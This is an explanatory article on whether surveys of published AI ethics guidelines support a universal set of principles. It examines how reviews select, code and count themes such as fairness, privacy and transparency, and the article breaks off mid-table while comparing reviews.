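# Can universal AI ethics principles be found by surveying published guidelines?

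## What AI ethics principles are and why people look for a common set

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of what artificial intelligence (AI), or the people who make and use it, should respect. Typical subjects are fairness, privacy, transparency and human control. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published hundreds of documents that list such principles, and several teams of researchers have compared these documents to look for principles they share. Any shared principles might serve as a universal set, a single list that holds for every country and every kind of organisation. How far a survey of published documents can support such a set depends on what "universal" means and how deeply the documents agree.

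### What the documents contain and who issues them

A recent example is the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs discussions on international affairs. King Charles had met AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September, as Constantin reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with participants who included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with figures from government, universities and charities. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should fall fairly, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Ditchley intends the principles as a yardstick for companies and governments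 when AI leads to choices that nobody has faced before, not as a system of regulation.

A typical document is a list of this kind, with a sentence or short paragraph under each heading. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) summarises the Australian Government's list. One principle is that AI systems "should benefit individuals, society, and the environment". Another is that they should "respect and uphold privacy rights and regulations" and keep data secure. A tax office and an advertising company could probably both accept either principle without changing what they do.

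Companies and governments issue the most AI ethics guidelines. Of the 84 documents collected by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*, 19 came from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Academic and research institutions produced nine, intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight, and non-profit organisations and professional associations seven each. Twenty-four of the documents address the issuer's own staff, members or circle, 27 address several groups, and 13 name no audience.

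Almost none of these documents is legally binding. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) classed 98% of its 200 documents as non-binding guidelines and 4.5% as proposing binding rules (a document could fall into both classes). Among the documents from governments, which can legislate, only 18.7% propose binding rules. Only 2% of the 200 contain tools for putting a principle into effect, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for removing bias from a model.

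The best-known international texts are recommendations too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted one in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes both as political commitments without legal force. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and binds private companies as well as governments.

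Most of the documents that the reviewers found appeared within a few years. In the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, 88% date from between 2017 and April 2019, when the search ended. In the larger set of Corrêa and colleagues, 64.5% date from 2017 to 2019, and 30.5% from 2018 alone. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals contributed to the increase. In 2016 journalists showed that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. The 2018 peak may also be partly a result of how Corrêa and colleagues gathered documents, since they started from two existing collections and would have ended up with more documents from the years those collections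 covered best. New documents are still appearing. Less than three months before the Dumfries House text, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a research centre on AI ethics adopted a joint declaration in Riyadh on "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026).

### Why people want a core set

An organisation that wants to commit to AI ethics now has to decide whether to write its own principles or endorse someone else's, and legislators face a similar choice when they look for principles to build on. In *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (November 2021), the philosopher Ravit Dotan described three hopes behind the search for a core set: that it would save organisations from starting afresh, that it would prevent them from cherry-picking (choosing or rewording principles to fit what they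 already do), and that it could guide regulation. Corrêa and colleagues likewise offer their findings as a guide to the minimum requirements that future laws should protect.

These purposes differ in how much agreement they need. A company that only wants to save drafting time needs only a respectable list of headings. Preventing cherry-picking requires a fixed list, with terms defined clearly enough for an outsider to hold the company to them. Regulators need rules definite enough to decide a case. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) mentions a more modest benefit, which is that a set of principles gives developers a common vocabulary. People can use that vocabulary even when they disagree.

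Dotan thought a unique core set of principles was unlikely to emerge, because reviewers choose different documents and methods and so arrive at different lists. Even if one did emerge, Dotan argued, adopting it everywhere could worsen imbalances of power, since a small elite formulated the principles.

### Three meanings of "universal"

People may call a principle universal because everyone endorses it, because it is valid for everyone, or because everyone can use it.

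Whether principles are *endorsed everywhere* can be checked by looking at who has signed or published them. UNESCO's recommendation comes closest, with 193 countries behind it, though it is addressed to governments and offers companies only guidance. The word "universal" in a title is little evidence of such endorsement. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* of 2018 contain twelve principles, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) says their endorsers were technology policy experts and civil society organisations.

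A principle is *valid everywhere* if it holds for people whether or not they accept it. The best-known modern attempt to state such principles comes from medicine. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy, and justice. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarises beneficence as the duty to do good, prevent harm and weigh good against harm, and non-maleficence as the duty not to inflict harm. Respect for autonomy forbids controlling other people's choices and requires doctors to inform patients and help them decide. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens.

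The Belmont Report, an American statement on research ethics from the same year, treated beneficence and non-maleficence as one principle. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that Beauchamp and Childress separated them because they considered the duty not to injure others stricter than the duty to help them.

Reasoning from a few such principles is called principlism. In later editions Beauchamp and Childress put more weight on its foundation, a "common morality" that *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* describes as "applicable to all persons in all places". To apply the principles to a particular patient, a doctor has to specify them, which means turning them into rules definite enough to decide the case, and balance them when they conflict. Corrêa and colleagues see a form of principlism in most of the AI documents they read.

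A principle is *usable everywhere* if people in any setting can act on it with the institutions and resources they have. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries about common AI ethics values. One expert described farmers who ask how an AI tool predicts rain. Nobody can tell them, and they grow uneasy about sharing their data. The tool's makers may have endorsed transparency, but the farmers still have no explanation they can use. A study of 14 interviews can show that this kind of failure occurs, but not how often.

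A principle can be universal in one of these three senses without being universal in the others. Every government could sign a principle that is mistaken, or one that half of them have no means to apply, and a valid principle might have few supporters. Published documents are direct evidence only of endorsement, and only by the organisations that published them.

### Four levels of agreement

Endorsement of a principle can be shallow or deep. Two documents may share only a word, or they may also agree on its meaning, on the rule that follows from it, and on what should happen when it conflicts with another principle. For example, suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic program on old patient records, and the hospital, its software supplier and the patients' association have each published a list of principles that includes "privacy".

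So far they agree on the word "privacy", as many issuers do. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and found that 47 refer to privacy.

The meaning of privacy is less settled. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers often leave it undefined. Some treat it as a value to uphold, others as a right to protect. Many connect it with data protection or security, and a few with freedom or trust. The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed questioned whose privacy is at stake. They described privacy as something that families and communities hold and negotiate together, and one contrasted the Western concern for the individual with the extended family in Māori culture. If privacy is shared in this way, a patient's consent may not be enough to release a record that also reveals something about relatives.

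Even if all three parties agree that privacy means each patient's control over personal data, they can still disagree about the rule. The patients' association may want the hospital to ask every former patient again, while the supplier may think removing the names is enough. The documents in the 2019 review propose a similar range of measures. Some call for technical measures, such as collecting less data, restricting access to it, or differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. Others call for more research and public awareness, or for certificates and new laws. Corrêa and colleagues note that many documents declare privacy essential but only a few define good privacy criteria. People who write a rule can also settle what privacy means without intending to. For example, an expert in the study by Oguine and colleagues objected that privacy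 laws "only recognize the individual".

Finally, principles can conflict. If the program works badly for a minority group because the hospital holds few of its members' records, fairness is a reason to collect more data about them, while privacy is a reason to collect less. Jobin and colleagues highlight this tension between using ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data. They found it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve such conflicts. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* points out that developers left to themselves may each strike a different balance. Two hospitals with identical lists of principles could therefore treat the same records in opposite ways.

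### How a review works

A review is a study that collects many documents and reports which principles they contain. The review by Jobin and colleagues is a convenient example because they describe each step.

No central library of AI ethics documents existed, so they began with four web pages that collect links, which yielded 27 documents. Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" added 28 more. They found another 17 by following up the references in these documents, and the last 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

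To be included, a document had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, come from an institution, refer to AI or a related notion in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. Each rule shapes the result before anyone reads the documents for their content, and the language rule does so most plainly.

The next step was coding, which means labelling passages by topic so that researchers can count and compare them. One researcher worked through all the documents and attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The researcher developed the labels while reading. Corrêa and colleagues instead gave their readers a list of principles from earlier reviews to look for, and revised the list afterwards. Using a list makes readers more consistent, but it may also make them quicker to find the principles on it.

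The reviewers then grouped similar labels into themes. Jobin and colleagues sorted theirs into thirteen categories and merged these into eleven. Their theme of "justice and fairness" includes equality, diversity, non-discrimination, access and the right to redress. They took the theme names from the ethics literature, and put calls for safety, security and precaution under "non-maleficence", a term familiar from medical ethics. Corrêa and colleagues created a theme only if it had more than ten mentions and did not fit into another. Grouping is unavoidable when hundreds of phrases overlap, but it means that two documents can count as agreeing on a theme without sharing a single principle, for example when one discusses biased data and the other the right to appeal.

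Finally, researchers count the themes, usually by the number of documents in which each appears. A passing mention then counts as much as a whole chapter. Some researchers record more detail. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares governance frameworks using a coding sheet with a yes-or-no column for each principle, along with columns for the number of mentions, the depth of treatment on a scale from one to five, and key excerpts. The sheet also records whether the document defines its principles clearly and whether it provides concrete means of carrying them out.

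## Reviews in which researchers read and coded the documents

The strongest evidence for a common core of principles comes from researchers who read the documents and recorded which principles each one contained. Six such reviews cover between six and 200 documents each, and much the same categories rank near the top: fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency and safety. The strength of this evidence depends on which documents the reviewers included and how they categorized the contents.

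### Short lists of prominent documents

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, worked with only six documents. They wanted recent, high-profile statements about AI and society as a whole, from bodies of at least national standing. Their choices were:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California
- the Montréal Declaration
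- *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineering association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers
- five principles from a committee of the British House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association founded by large technology companies.

All six are available in English, and together they contain 47 principles.

Floridi and Cowls started from the four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and asked how well the 47 principles fitted under them. Most did, and the rest concerned understanding how an AI system works and knowing who answers for it. They combined these two concerns into a fifth principle, explicability. They concluded that the documents overlap enough for the five principles to serve as a framework for laws, technical standards and good practice.

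The five headings, though, are so general that almost any principle could fit under them. Privacy, for instance, went under non-maleficence. The fact that five headings were enough for all 47 principles doesn't show that they are the right five. A reader who had started from a list of human rights might have sorted the same principles just as neatly under different headings.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and used a stricter test for which documents to include. Hagendorff searched Google and five academic databases for documents no more than five years old, then excluded texts that concerned a single country, with exceptions for the United States, China and the European Union as the three largest AI powers. Hagendorff also excluded texts about only one aspect of AI ethics, texts about robotics or big data rather than AI, and most company policies,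 but kept a few policies that press coverage had made well known, such as Google's and Microsoft's. Hagendorff mentions no rule about language.

A guideline received a tick for an issue only if it discussed the issue in at least a paragraph, unless the whole text was so short that it mentioned each issue only briefly. The exception matters for a list like Microsoft's, which has 75 words and received six ticks. The 2019 edition of the IEEE text has 108,092 words and received 18.

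In the table in the preprint of Hagendorff (2020), privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines (81%), and transparency, safety and the common good each appear in 15 (71%). The journal version compares 22 guidelines, which is apparently why other accounts give lower percentages. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, describe a sample of 21 but report 77% for privacy, accountability and fairness and 68% for transparency, which match 17 and 15 out of 22.

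Hagendorff concluded that accountability, privacy and fairness seem to be the minimum requirements for an "ethically sound" AI system, but also observed that the most frequent issues are the ones engineers can most easily express in mathematics and address with software. This makes the agreement look less impressive, since the issuers may agree on fairness and privacy partly because technical tools for both already exist. Only the two IEEE texts discuss cultural differences in how to design ethical AI, and only one guideline mentions hidden harms such as energy use and low-paid data labelling.

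The highest figures come from Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), who examined 36 documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team drew on many types of institution, left out data science and robotics, and was among the first to include documents from Latin America. The team grouped the principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Safety and security appeared in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each.

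Fjeld and colleagues suggested that the eight themes might be the normative core of a principle-based approach to AI, at least among the communities that write such documents. Of these reviews, only theirs found a theme that appeared in every document. But they chose 36 documents, a small fraction of what existed by then, and a reviewer who picks prominent, general statements of principle will mostly get texts written to be comprehensive.

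### Wider searches

Jobin and colleagues searched much more widely, in five languages, and accepted almost any institutional text that expressed a moral preference about AI. Their 84 documents include a report on AI and privacy by the Norwegian data protection authority and a World Economic Forum paper on preventing discrimination in machine learning. Texts like these don't attempt a full list of principles. If the Norwegian report didn't mention solidarity, that would hardly mean the authority rejects it. A wide search therefore lowers the percentages for reasons that have little to do with disagreement, which makes the high counts in the following table more impressive than they look.

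| Theme | Documents (of 84) | Some of the labels it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
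| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Five themes appear in more than half of the documents, but none appears in all of them. Transparency, the most common theme, is missing from 11. The count of five depends on the threshold, and a threshold of two thirds would have left four. Beneficence would have been a sixth theme if two more documents had mentioned it.

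Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around the five leading themes, but with "substantive divergence" over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out. They also noted that some philosophers regard transparency, the most common theme, as a condition that helps or hinders other ethical aims rather than an ethical principle in itself. That might partly explain why it was the most common, since people with different aims can all want to see how a system works.

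In Jobin and colleagues' review, one researcher labelled the passages and two checked the categories, but the review published no figure for how often two people gave the same passage the same label.

Corrêa and colleagues objected to choosing documents by their fame, arguing that a study of what the world thinks about AI ethics should include as many viewpoints as possible. They started from two public collections, with 167 documents from the German organisation AlgorithmWatch and 90 from a project called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. After removing duplicates, they added texts in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish from web searches, for a total of 200 documents from 37 countries. Unlike Hagendorff or Fjeld and colleagues, they included documents on software development, data science and robotics.

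Each member of the team read a share of the documents. One member then went through them all again to apply a single standard, and the team settled doubtful cases together. This makes the coding consistent, although one reader's habits can affect all 200 entries. The team also released its data so that readers can check any classification. According to Corrêa and colleagues, none of the three earlier reviews they discuss (by Jobin, Hagendorff and Fjeld) allowed this.

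The five most frequent themes in Corrêa and colleagues' review resemble those of the earlier reviews. The main difference is a group that combines reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which 78% of the documents mention. The top five are the same in North America and Europe, but in Asia accountability falls to sixth, behind beneficence and non-maleficence. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the documents contain at least 17 groups of principles and offered these as areas of consensus for lawmakers to build on.

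A theme needed only a little over ten mentions, or about one document in twenty, to count among the "at least 17", so the figure does not mean that the documents agree on 17 points. Corrêa and colleagues list two of the themes, labour rights and truthfulness, among the least mentioned. The evidence for consensus comes from the few themes mentioned most often.

The ranking also changed over time. In the 2014 documents, fairness, reliability and dignity ranked highest, and transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability ranked first in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The 2014 figures are probably based on few documents, since nearly two thirds of the set dates from 2017 to 2019. Still, a core set of principles based on the 2014 documents would have given dignity a leading place and might have left out transparency.

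### A count of national declarations

Shared regulation depends most on agreement among governments, which Haidar (2026) set out to measure in *Ethics Without Teeth?*. The study covers 54 declarations published between 2017 and 2025. Nine come from international bodies and initiatives such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G7. The other 45 are national declarations from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, which Haidar chose because they were prominent in earlier comparisons. Haidar left out Australia because a single country could not represent a region. The study does not state which languages the declarations could be in.

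Haidar coded all the declarations alone, using the section of each that lists its principles and recording every principle as present or absent. Haidar argued that a second coder was unnecessary because copying from explicit lists leaves so little to interpretation. That is true of a heading such as "privacy", but less true of the decision to file "do no harm", "beneficence" and "social and environmental benefits" under societal or environmental well-being, which another coder might have made differently.

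Haidar's main result is "universal adoption" of four principles, with societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy each scoring 100%. The score is the share of the four regions in which more than half of the declarations contain the principle, so the only possible values are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A score of 100% does not mean that every declaration contains the principle.

Suppose each of the four regions has eight declarations, and five of the eight mention fairness. All four regions pass and fairness scores 100%, although 12 of the 32 declarations don't mention it. Each region in Haidar's data probably does have about eight declarations, because the regional percentages are all multiples of one eighth (13%, 25%, 38% and so on). If one more or one fewer declaration mentions a principle, its score can change by 25 points.

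The privacy figures show how fragile this scoring is. Haidar reports that 88% of the Asian declarations mention privacy but only 50% of the European ones do. The study's rule requires more than half, so Europe should not count and privacy should score 75%. The appendix, which lists the principles in each declaration, gives a different result. It lists privacy for five of the eight European countries, which is enough to count, and fairness or non-discrimination for only four, although the text reports 75% for fairness. Accountability scores 100% in the abstract and the results table but 75% in the discussion.

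Haidar concluded that a shared ethical baseline is emerging across regions, although most of the declarations state values without any means of enforcing them. The regional percentages support a weaker version of the first claim. Well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy are common in national declarations on all four continents, but none has been declared by every government.

### How grouping changes a count

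When reviewers merge two themes, they count every document that mentions either one, so the total is at least as high as the count for the more common theme. Broad themes therefore tend to look more widely shared than narrow ones.

Jobin and colleagues found "justice and fairness", for example, in 68 of 84 documents. The theme combines more than a dozen labels. Jobin and colleagues cite the documents behind each idea, so readers can reconstruct part of the theme. In the table below, the second column gives the number of documents they cite for an idea, and the third gives the number of different documents cited in that row and all the rows above it.

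| Idea within "justice and fairness" | Documents cited | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 16 | 16 |
| Unwanted bias | 15 | 26 |
| Discrimination | 15 | 37 |
| Diversity, inclusion or equality | 17 | 45 |
| Appeal, redress or remedy | 14 | 49 |
| Fair access to AI, data or benefits | 14 | 55 |

No single row covers more than 17 documents, about a fifth of the set, and the six rows together cover 55. Most of the other 13 documents in the theme are cited for related matters, such as the labour market or ways of testing for bias. Jobin and colleagues may not have cited every document for every idea, so the figures in the second column are minimums. But even if the true figures were twice as high, each row would still cover less than half of the documents.

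The rows overlap surprisingly little. Jobin and colleagues cite only one document, a 2018 declaration by data protection authorities, for all three of fairness, bias and discrimination.

The merger is still defensible, because a company that promises to remove bias and a ministry that forbids discrimination are often worried about the same thing, and counting them separately would hide a real agreement. The case for including the right to appeal is weaker. Removing bias is a task for the people who build a system, whereas an appeal gives something to the person the system has judged, and a company could remove bias thoroughly without offering any appeal. The figure of 68 is therefore good evidence that most issuers are concerned with some form of just treatment, but poor evidence of support for any particular form.

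Splitting has the opposite effect. Hagendorff counted transparency and explainability separately and found them in 15 and 10 of the 21 guidelines, which puts transparency joint fourth with safety and the common good. Jobin and colleagues treat the two as one theme. Merging them in Hagendorff's table puts the combined theme first, with at least 18 of the same 21 guidelines.

Corrêa and colleagues began with 17 principles from earlier reviews and regrouped them as they went along, ending with a different list of 17 themes. They merged accessibility, diversity and inclusion into one theme, combined auditability with transparency, and stopped listing solidarity separately. They also added children's rights, education, labour rights and truthfulness. One of the final themes combines freedom, autonomy, democratic values and "technological sovereignty", so a document that defends a person's right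 to make their own decisions can count towards the same total as one in which a government wants to depend less on foreign technology.

The number of labels grouped under each principle in the first table gives a rough way to judge how reliable its count is. The count of 68 documents for "justice and fairness" combines more than a dozen labels, and the count of 73 for transparency combines eight. Privacy's count of 47 includes hardly any label besides "privacy", so it may be better evidence that issuers share a word than the 68 for justice and fairness. Trust and dignity, each with a single label, might have ranked higher if the reviewers had counted more labels under them.

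### What a frequent heading is evidence of

The six reviews have similar results, but they aren't six independent confirmations, because they share much of their evidence. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed include all six that Floridi and Cowls used and 18 of the 21 in Hagendorff's preprint. Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff also both counted an earlier review, *AI4People*, as one of their documents. In it, Floridi and other researchers had proposed the five principles in 2018 after comparing existing documents. Haidar chose national declarations partly because earlier reviewers had made them prominent.

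The issuers also borrow from each other. In Haidar's appendix, Brazil's plan follows the OECD principles, and Indonesia's strategy lists them beside the country's own state philosophy. Adopting someone else's list is a form of endorsement, and it may be the most useful form for a regulator who wants countries to work from one text. But it is little evidence of whether Brazilians or Indonesians would have arrived at the same principles by themselves.

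Most of these counts cannot show convergence, which means that agreement is growing. To show growth, a reviewer has to compare earlier documents with later ones. Jobin and colleagues counted themes once, across documents that mostly appeared within about two years, and did not report the counts by year. The yearly rankings from Corrêa and colleagues do show change over time, but the change is a shift of attention from one principle to another. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that the researchers behind the early syntheses mainly looked for convergence. Researchers looking for common ground have a reason to prefer broad themes, which produce higher counts.

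With those allowances, the reviews give solid evidence that institutions publishing AI principles in languages the reviewers could read very often mention fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency and safety. This holds whether the reviewers took a few famous texts or 200 chosen less selectively, and whether they started from medical ethics, an earlier list or the documents themselves. Someone drafting a new set of principles can expect readers to recognise these headings and notice if one is missing.

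Issuers can use the same heading to mean different things, or even to take opposing positions, and a count of headings doesn't show this. Jobin and colleagues counted 28 documents that refer to trust. Most of the issuers want people to trust AI more, but one warns against trusting it too much.

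## Computer word counts and comparisons between reviews

Two teams coding the same passages by hand might sort them differently. A computer program applies the same rule to every document and can process hundreds quickly, but people still have to choose the documents and the words to search for.

### Keyword counting

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 lists of principles. They used mainly the principles' titles, adding further text where a title made no sense alone. They then chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and "AGI/ASI", which covers AI that would match or surpass human abilities in general. Each topic had a short list of keywords, which for fairness were fairness, justice, bias, discrimination and prejudice.

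The researchers extended the lists to catch other wordings, using word2vec, a method that represents each word as a row of numbers (a vector) calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. For each keyword, the program ranked other words by this measure. The researchers read down the ranking until they reached a word whose meaning was clearly different from the keyword's, then discarded that word and everything below it. This added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness" to the group for "fairness". They counted a list of principles as covering a topic if any word from the extended group appeared in it at least once.

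The extended lists matched many more topics than the short ones in the same 27 texts. Zeng and colleagues took this as a gain in accuracy, and it probably was, but it also means that the amount of agreement found depends on how many synonyms a researcher allows.

The results also depend on which theme researchers assign each word to. Zeng and colleagues put "equity" and "inequality" under sharing, so a company that promised only to reduce inequality would count towards sharing and not fairness. Jobin and colleagues put equality under justice and fairness. Zeng and colleagues also treated "human control" as a keyword for safety, whereas Fjeld and colleagues made it a separate theme.

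Some words can belong to two topics. The Asilomar principles use "race" for competition between developers, which concerns collaboration, while a trade union's principles use it in "gender, race, sexual orientation", which concerns fairness. A person reading the sentence sees the difference at once. Zeng and colleagues describe a subtler case, transparency. Some issuers want it so that people can check whether a decision was fair, and others want it so that engineers can find out why a system failed. The Asilomar principles name these two aims separately, but most issuers pick one or mix them up.

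A single hit is also weak evidence of how seriously an issuer takes a topic. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles touched on eight of the ten topics but came only 16th by number of keywords. The software company SAP came tenth by keywords and joint 14th by topics, because it wrote at length about a few. Zeng and colleagues warned that a missing topic may only reflect a different emphasis. They thought no single list was complete and wanted to link the lists in a larger framework, not find a core set.

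### The MapAIE collection

Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) did the largest of these word counts in *Mapping AI Ethics*. They began with 730 documents that earlier reviews or public collections had cited. They dropped 53 that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not address AI and its ethics, and 74 that contained descriptions or legislation but no recommendations. The remaining 436 form a collection called MapAIE.

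Four people made these decisions. To check their consistency, three of them judged a tenth of the 730 documents again without seeing the first verdict. Their agreement was 0.712 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the sample was small, the true value could plausibly be between 0.58 and 0.85. This measures agreement about which documents belong in the collection, so it isn't evidence that readers would agree on the principles in them. The entry rules are also unclear about facial recognition. Télécom Paris' datasheet for *Mapping AI Ethics* excludes documents that deal only with facial recognition, but the paper describes machine learning for face recognition as fully in scope.

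The team then had a program group the vocabulary without giving it a list of principles. The program cut the texts into passages of 40 words and grouped words that tended to occur in the same passages. This produced six groups: two technical, two regulatory, one about business and one too general to characterise. Gornet and colleagues reduced these to three main vocabularies. Technical passages are mostly descriptive and cover models and their applications. Regulatory passages cover data and law, and use "must" and "shall". Business passages cover strategies, plans and staying competitive.

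This result differs in kind from a count of principles and is less encouraging for a universal set. When the team narrowed the collection to documents that mention fairness, it found almost the same groups. Fairness has spread into all three vocabularies, so readers can no longer infer much about the type of document from the fact that it mentions fairness.

### Three counts of fairness

Gornet and colleagues report three figures for how many of the 436 documents deal with fairness, and the figures are far apart.

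Some form of "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of the documents, or about 314. The review's own fairness theme, which used the keywords "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias", appears in 48%, or about 209. At least a hundred documents must therefore use the adjective "fair" but not "fairness" or "bias". Some of those could be about fair competition or fair wages.

The third count used the keywords that Jobin and colleagues had listed for "justice and fairness", and it came to only 78 documents, or 18%. Jobin's list is longer than the others and includes "fairness" itself, so if one match were enough, it should have matched more documents than the shorter lists did. The program must have required something stricter, such as several keywords in one document, but the paper does not state the rule. Similarly, the word "privacy" appears in 305 documents, but the subset built from Jobin's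 privacy keywords has 106.

The 78 therefore depends on an unstated matching rule and doesn't measure how many issuers care about fairness. The table below shows how much the order of the themes changes between Jobin's hand coding and this keyword search.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, by hand (84 documents) | Gornet and colleagues, by keyword (436 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 59% |
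| Justice and fairness | 81% | 18% |
| Responsibility | 71% | 35% |
| Privacy | 56% | 24% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 6% |
| Trust | 33% | 64% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 36% |
| Dignity | 15% | 28% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 7% |

Trust rises from sixth place to first, and justice and fairness falls from second to seventh. Part of the change could be real, because the larger collection includes later documents and "trustworthy AI" became a stock phrase in European policy after Jobin's search ended. But a program that searches for "trust" also counts passing uses of the word that express no principle, which a human coder can ignore.

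Preparing the text for counting also caused problems. The program deleted every word of fewer than three letters, including "AI". The most widespread word, "use", appeared in only 331 of the 436 documents, which is implausibly few for texts that give advice about a technology. The program may have failed to extract all the text from some web pages and PDFs, in which case all the percentages are somewhat too low.

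*Comment l’éthique de l’IA parle d’équité* (Allègre, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) used a program to parse the 1,201 sentences containing "fairness" in a wider version of the collection, with 553 documents. The word was the subject of a verb 63 times and the object of a preposition 731 times. In the program's diagrams of meaning, "fairness" was placed directly under "and" 476 times, most often alongside transparency or accountability, and under "define" only 57 times.

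Allègre and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a buzzword in these documents. The grammar alone is weak support, because abstract nouns are often objects of prepositions in English and the study does not compare fairness with any other noun. They also acknowledge that the automatic diagrams contain errors. The lists are better evidence, because an issuer can write "fairness, transparency and accountability" without explaining any of the three, and a keyword search still counts all three.

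### Topic modelling on 200 guidelines

Topic modelling is meant to spare researchers from choosing keywords. A program such as BERTopic converts passages of text into vectors, groups nearby vectors and lists the typical words of each group. The researcher then names the groups. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* (2026) applied topic modelling to 200 guidelines published between 2014 and 2022, and also statistically analysed 17 principles fixed in advance.

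The statistical half of the preprint found transparency in 82.5% of the guidelines, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%. Labour rights appeared in 19.5% and children's rights in 6%. The preprint also reports that European guidelines emphasise data protection, North American ones emphasise corporate commitment and Asian ones emphasise the governance of technology.

This preprint probably reuses the data that Corrêa and colleagues had released for others to use, so it probably doesn't independently confirm their review. Both studies have 200 documents and 17 principles, and both find reliability in 78% of the documents. Both lists of principles include children's rights and labour rights, themes that Corrêa and colleagues had added themselves. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* gives the dates of Corrêa's documents as 2014 to 2022, the same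 as in the preprint. Only the number of countries differs, at 46 against 37, possibly because the studies assigned documents from international bodies differently.

If the data are the same, the percentages for the 17 principles add no new institutions to the evidence, though the topic modelling would still be a new analysis of those documents. Its advantage over most of the hand-coded reviews is that it tracks change over time. Attention to human-centred AI grew by 2.2% a year and attention to corporate commitment by 2.4%. Those trends need some caution, because few of Corrêa's documents come from the earliest and latest years.

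### Would a review of reviews settle the matter?

The reviews disagree about which principles form the core, and this is the first of Dotan's two objections to the search for universal principles. Dotan compared five reviews: those by Jobin, Hagendorff, Fjeld and Zeng and their colleagues, and by Floridi and Cowls. Each produced a different set of themes, which Dotan expected because the reviewers had made different choices.

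Dotan argued that looking for themes the reviews share would only repeat the problem. Whoever compares the reviews has to decide which ones to include, which method to use and how to apply it, and people will again decide differently. Their comparisons would produce several sets of "unifying unifying themes", and there would be no more reason to stop at one of those than at one of the original lists.

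At least two published comparisons can be used to test this prediction. Catharina Rudschies and colleagues, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared four reviews and found only one principle, justice and fairness, that was listed as core in all four. Gornet and colleagues compared seven and found five themes in all of them: privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. One would expect seven reviews to have less in common than four, so the difference must come from the rules each team used to compare them.

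Three reviews, by Fjeld, Jobin and Hagendorff, are in both comparisons. Starting with Rudschies and colleagues' rules and changing them one at a time shows where the other four themes come from.

| Change to the rules | Principles that every remaining review shares |
|---|---|
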